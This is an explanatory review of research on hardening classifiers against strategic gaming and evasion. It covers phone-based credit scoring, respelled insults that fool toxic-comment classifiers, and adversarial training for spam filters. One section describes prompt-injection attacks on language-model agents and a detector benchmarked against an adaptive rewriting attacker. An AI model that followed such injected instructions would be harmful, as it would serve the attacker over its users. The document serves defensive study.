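If β is 2 and c is 0.1, a person sends 20 extra texts and gains 40 points. Someone who finds gaming harder, with a c of 0.25, sends 8 extra texts and gains 16. The damage comes from the 24-point gap between them, which reflects how good they are at gaming, not whether they will repay a loan. If everybody gained 40 points, the designer could subtract 40 from every score. Lowering β to 1 reduces the gap to 6 points, but the score then makes less use of whatever the texts reveal about the borrower.

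To strike this balance over many features, Björkegren and colleagues choose the weights that minimise

Σ (y − β₀ − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²

Here y is the true value the model should predict, x is the person's usual behaviour, β₀ is a constant and C holds the costs of changing each feature. Ordinary regression uses the same formula without the predicted gaming, C⁻¹β. Like RAD, the method trains the model on how people are expected to respond to it, but it takes the costs from an experiment instead of assuming them.

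In the experiment, 1,557 people in Kenya installed an app that recorded their phone use. In some weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen reward for changing one habit, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. For each extra cent of reward, people sent about 25 more texts but called only 0.5 more people during working hours. Gaming was 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability than for someone at the 10th.

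Beginners might not know the best tricks, which would make gaming look harder than it is for experienced people. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked focus groups for the easiest ways to change each habit and shared what they learned with all the participants, which the spam experiment did not do.

Finally, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, having a high income. It used an ordinary model for some people and the hardened one for others, and the researchers varied how much people knew about the rule. Revealing the rule reduced predictive performance by an average of 23 per cent for the ordinary model, but only about 8 per cent for the hardened one. This is a much more direct test than rescoring old attempts, because people were responding to the hardened rule.

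Some of the models had little accuracy to lose. With three features, the number used in the experiment's rules, phone habits explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in income and less than half a per cent of the variation in intelligence test scores, but 62 per cent of the variation in overall phone activity. The percentage losses therefore don't show that the hardened model was good at guessing who had a high income.

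Measuring how hard it is for people to remove "free" could have corrected the penalty in the four-word example. A designer who paid people to remove the word would soon have seen them write "fr3e". But a 500-word filter would need 500 such measurements, and more for words that people change together. Even with over 1,500 participants, Björkegren and colleagues could measure only a selection of habits, and had too little data to estimate how changing one habit affected how hard it was to change another.

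### Misspellings collected from the web

Collecting edits that people have already made costs far less than running an experiment. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) built ANTHRO, the program that supplied the respelled insults for *NoisyHate*, in *Perturbations in the Wild*. It searched 18 million sentences, many from collections of abusive comments, and converted each word to a code based mainly on its sound, so "dirty" and "dirrrty" get the same code. ANTHRO counts words as respellings of each other if they have the same code and differ by only a few letters. It found over 600,000 respellings.

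ANTHRO can also attack a classifier. Like TextFooler, it replaces the most influential words one at a time, but it uses recorded respellings instead of words of similar meaning. The attack is therefore optimisation-based but limited to edits people have made. These edits are more realistic than those of TextBugger, an earlier program that invents typos by rule. A collection of 34 million news comments contained 56 per cent of the offensive respellings that ANTHRO could produce, compared with 7 per cent of those that TextBugger could produce.

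Le and colleagues combined ANTHRO with TextBugger and tested the attack after running three spelling-correction programs on the text. They report that it fooled BERT on about 83 per cent of the comments BERT had originally classified correctly, and RoBERTa on 91 per cent. With ANTHRO's human respellings alone, the averages were 63 and 84 per cent.

The researchers then collected respellings from a separate set of comments and retrained BERT on altered copies of its training examples. They also built a network that reads only the sound codes, so it can't tell "dirty" from "dirrrty". The table shows the share of comments on which attacks succeeded, for two of the three datasets:

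| Classifier | Human respellings: toxic comments | Human respellings: cyberbullying | With invented typos: toxic comments | With invented typos: cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 72% | 71% | 82% | 88% |
| BERT retrained on respellings | 41% | 35% | 72% | 67% |
| Network that reads only sounds | 14% | 15% | 86% | 92% |

Retraining roughly halved the success of human respellings but helped much less once the attacker could also invent typos. The gap was largest for the sound-based network, which relies on people's tendency to keep a word's sound when they respell it. It stopped most respellings that kept the sound but almost none of the attacks that changed it.

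Even the 41 and 35 per cent could be optimistic, because the defender had probably seen many of the attacker's respellings. The defender's training collection was 34 million news comments, apparently the same ones that contained over half of the offensive respellings in ANTHRO's list. The program inserted the respellings, and nobody tried to beat the retrained classifier by hand, although a person who finds that "mor0n" no longer works can make up a spelling that isn't in any collection.

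Real respellings seem better for training than invented ones. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) altered toxic comments by scrambling letters, swapping in similar-looking characters, misspelling words and repeating harmless phrases. On Wikipedia comments, this cut the share of toxic comments that BERT caught from 91 to 60 per cent. Training on similar changes raised it to 77 per cent, and BERT still caught 90 per cent of unaltered toxic comments. But the defender had to know in advance what the attacker would do. Kurita and colleagues also cite machine translation research by Belinkov and Bisk, in which training on artificial errors helped with similar artificial errors but not with the errors people naturally make.

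### Attacks that nobody could carry out

The attacks that take the least computation to train on change only the feature vector. An algorithm can produce thousands of them without checking that an email, program or file with those features could exist. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) examines whether training on such attacks protects classifiers of text, malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) against realistic ones. It concludes that this training can help, but only under specific conditions.

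Training on low-compute attacks did little to help the Android malware detector and the language classifiers mentioned earlier, so success on one kind of data is weak evidence of success on another.

The easier method did work in a test on prompt injection. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a detector that removes suspicious sentences from a document before a language-model agent reads it. (Vorobeychik also worked on the spam experiment and RAD.) For each sentence, an existing language model produces two lists of numbers. One represents the sentence alone, and the other measures how much the sentence changes the representation of the user's request and the whole document. A small network classifies the sentence from these numbers.

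The researchers hardened the network in two ways. The feature-space method shifted each number by up to a quarter of its average size, in the direction that best hid the attack, even if no sentence could have produced the result. The other method had a language model rewrite each malicious instruction in up to 21 ways. That model never saw the detector, so it couldn't search for weaknesses. In both cases, training minimised

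α × (loss on attacks) + (1 − α) × (loss on original data)

so a higher α means more attention to attacks. The researchers tested the results on an attacker that adapts. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each injected instruction over six rounds, after learning how the previous version had done against the defended agent. These are the results on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, with GPT-4o mini as the agent:

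| α | Feature-space: tasks completed | Feature-space: attacks succeeded | Rewriting: tasks completed | Rewriting: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no hardening) | 57.6% | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| 0.005 | 57.7% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 0.0% |

(Tasks completed are those without an attack, and attacks succeeded are shares of test cases.)

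The two methods had nearly the same effect, although only one trained on text that an attacker could send. Without any detector, the agent completed 65.8 per cent of tasks and attacks succeeded in 52.5 per cent of cases, so most of the protection came from the detector itself. Hardening removed some or all of the remaining 8 per cent, but removing the last part meant the agent completed fewer tasks, about a quarter fewer at α = 0.05 than with the unhardened detector.

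Hardening reduced task completion more on AgentDyn, which has longer and more complicated tasks. The same setting cut the share of completed tasks from 36.7 to 7.0 per cent with feature-space attacks and to 3.3 per cent with rewriting. With α at only 0.001, the share was about 9 points lower than without hardening, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. This change in training was probably too small to explain the difference. The figures for the hardened detectors are averages over three training runs, while those for the unhardened one appear to come from a single run, which may have been lucky.

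The best setting also depended on the application. Hardening barely reduced the agent's usefulness in banking tasks, but in tasks on the programming site GitHub it greatly reduced usefulness and added little security. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing α separately for each application.

No people attacked this detector, so the near-tie between the two training methods might not hold against human attackers. The modelled attacker had only six rounds per instruction, and even the much longer search by Nasr and colleagues missed attacks that people found.

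### An attacker that is too strong

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, argue that training against the strongest possible attacker can make a classifier worse. A designer might want to train this way when they don't know what attackers will do. But an unrestricted attacker can turn spam into something identical to a legitimate email, or into nonsense, because nothing in the model requires the message to sell anything. The classifier then learns to block messages that no spammer would send, and may block legitimate email too.

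Their model is a game in which the designer moves first. The designer chooses a classifier, the attacker finds the altered messages that best evade it, and the designer picks the classifier that does best after the attacker has responded. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the designer assumes the most harmful one. Benfield and colleagues add a limit on how far the attacker can move:

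similarity(x′, x) ≥ δ

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of the altered and original messages. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

In their example, a phishing email warns that the reader's account "has been compromised", and a sensible rewording says it is "in danger". The rewording has a similarity to the original of 0.992 and an attacker's loss of 0.869, where a lower loss means a better evasion. A string of random letters has a similarity of 0.735 and a loss of 0.443. An unrestricted attacker would therefore send the random letters, but any δ between 0.735 and 0.992 rules them out and still allows the rewording.

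The researchers trained on the earliest 2,000 emails in a collection of spam and legitimate mail from 1993 to 2006, then tested on later emails year by year. They did the same with genuine and fake Amazon reviews. The restricted model beat an ordinary classifier in every year, but did only slightly better than the unrestricted one. Its clearer advantage was that its results varied much less across 100 random starting points for training.

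These gains are smaller than they sound. The researchers tried several values of δ and several numbers of messages for the attacker to alter, then reported the best classifier for each year, which a designer couldn't have picked in advance. The distance between a typical classifier's yearly results and the ordinary classifier's was about 0.02 or less, on a performance scale from 0 to 1. This distance appears to combine all the years, in which case no single year differed by more than that.

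The choice of δ is also puzzling. The loosest limit they tested, 0.9, consistently gave the worst results. They used 0.999 for the comparison over 100 starting points. This stricter limit would rule out the sensible rewording in their own example, although the example used shorter feature vectors, so the numbers may not be comparable. The modelled attacker that gave the best results may have been one that hardly changed anything.

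The later spam in this test was real, but nobody wrote it to beat the hardened classifier. Some of it may have changed in response to other filters, and some because spammers had new products to sell. The test measures how well a classifier keeps working as spam changes, which matters to the owner of a spam filter, but it gives little evidence of how this one would perform once spammers started to probe it.

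None of these projects trained one version of a classifier on a model of human behaviour and another on worst-case attacks, then had the same people attack both. To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose a company receives 100 attacks for every 1,000 legitimate messages. A filter trained on records of human attacks stops 80 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1 legitimate message. A filter trained on worst-case attacks stops 95 but wrongly blocks 20. The second filter stops 15 more attacks but blocks 19 more legitimate messages, so it is the better choice only if letting an attack through is at least about 1.3 times as bad as blocking a legitimate message.

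Now suppose attackers learn which tricks the first filter catches and switch to ones that aren't in its records, so that filter stops only 40. If the second filter still stops 95, it prevents 55 more attacks for the same 19 lost messages, and is worth using even if a missed attack is only 0.35 times as bad as a lost message. Records of past attacks can therefore work well when attackers rarely adapt, but a defender whose attackers keep probing needs either broader protection or a steady supply of new attacks against the current filter.
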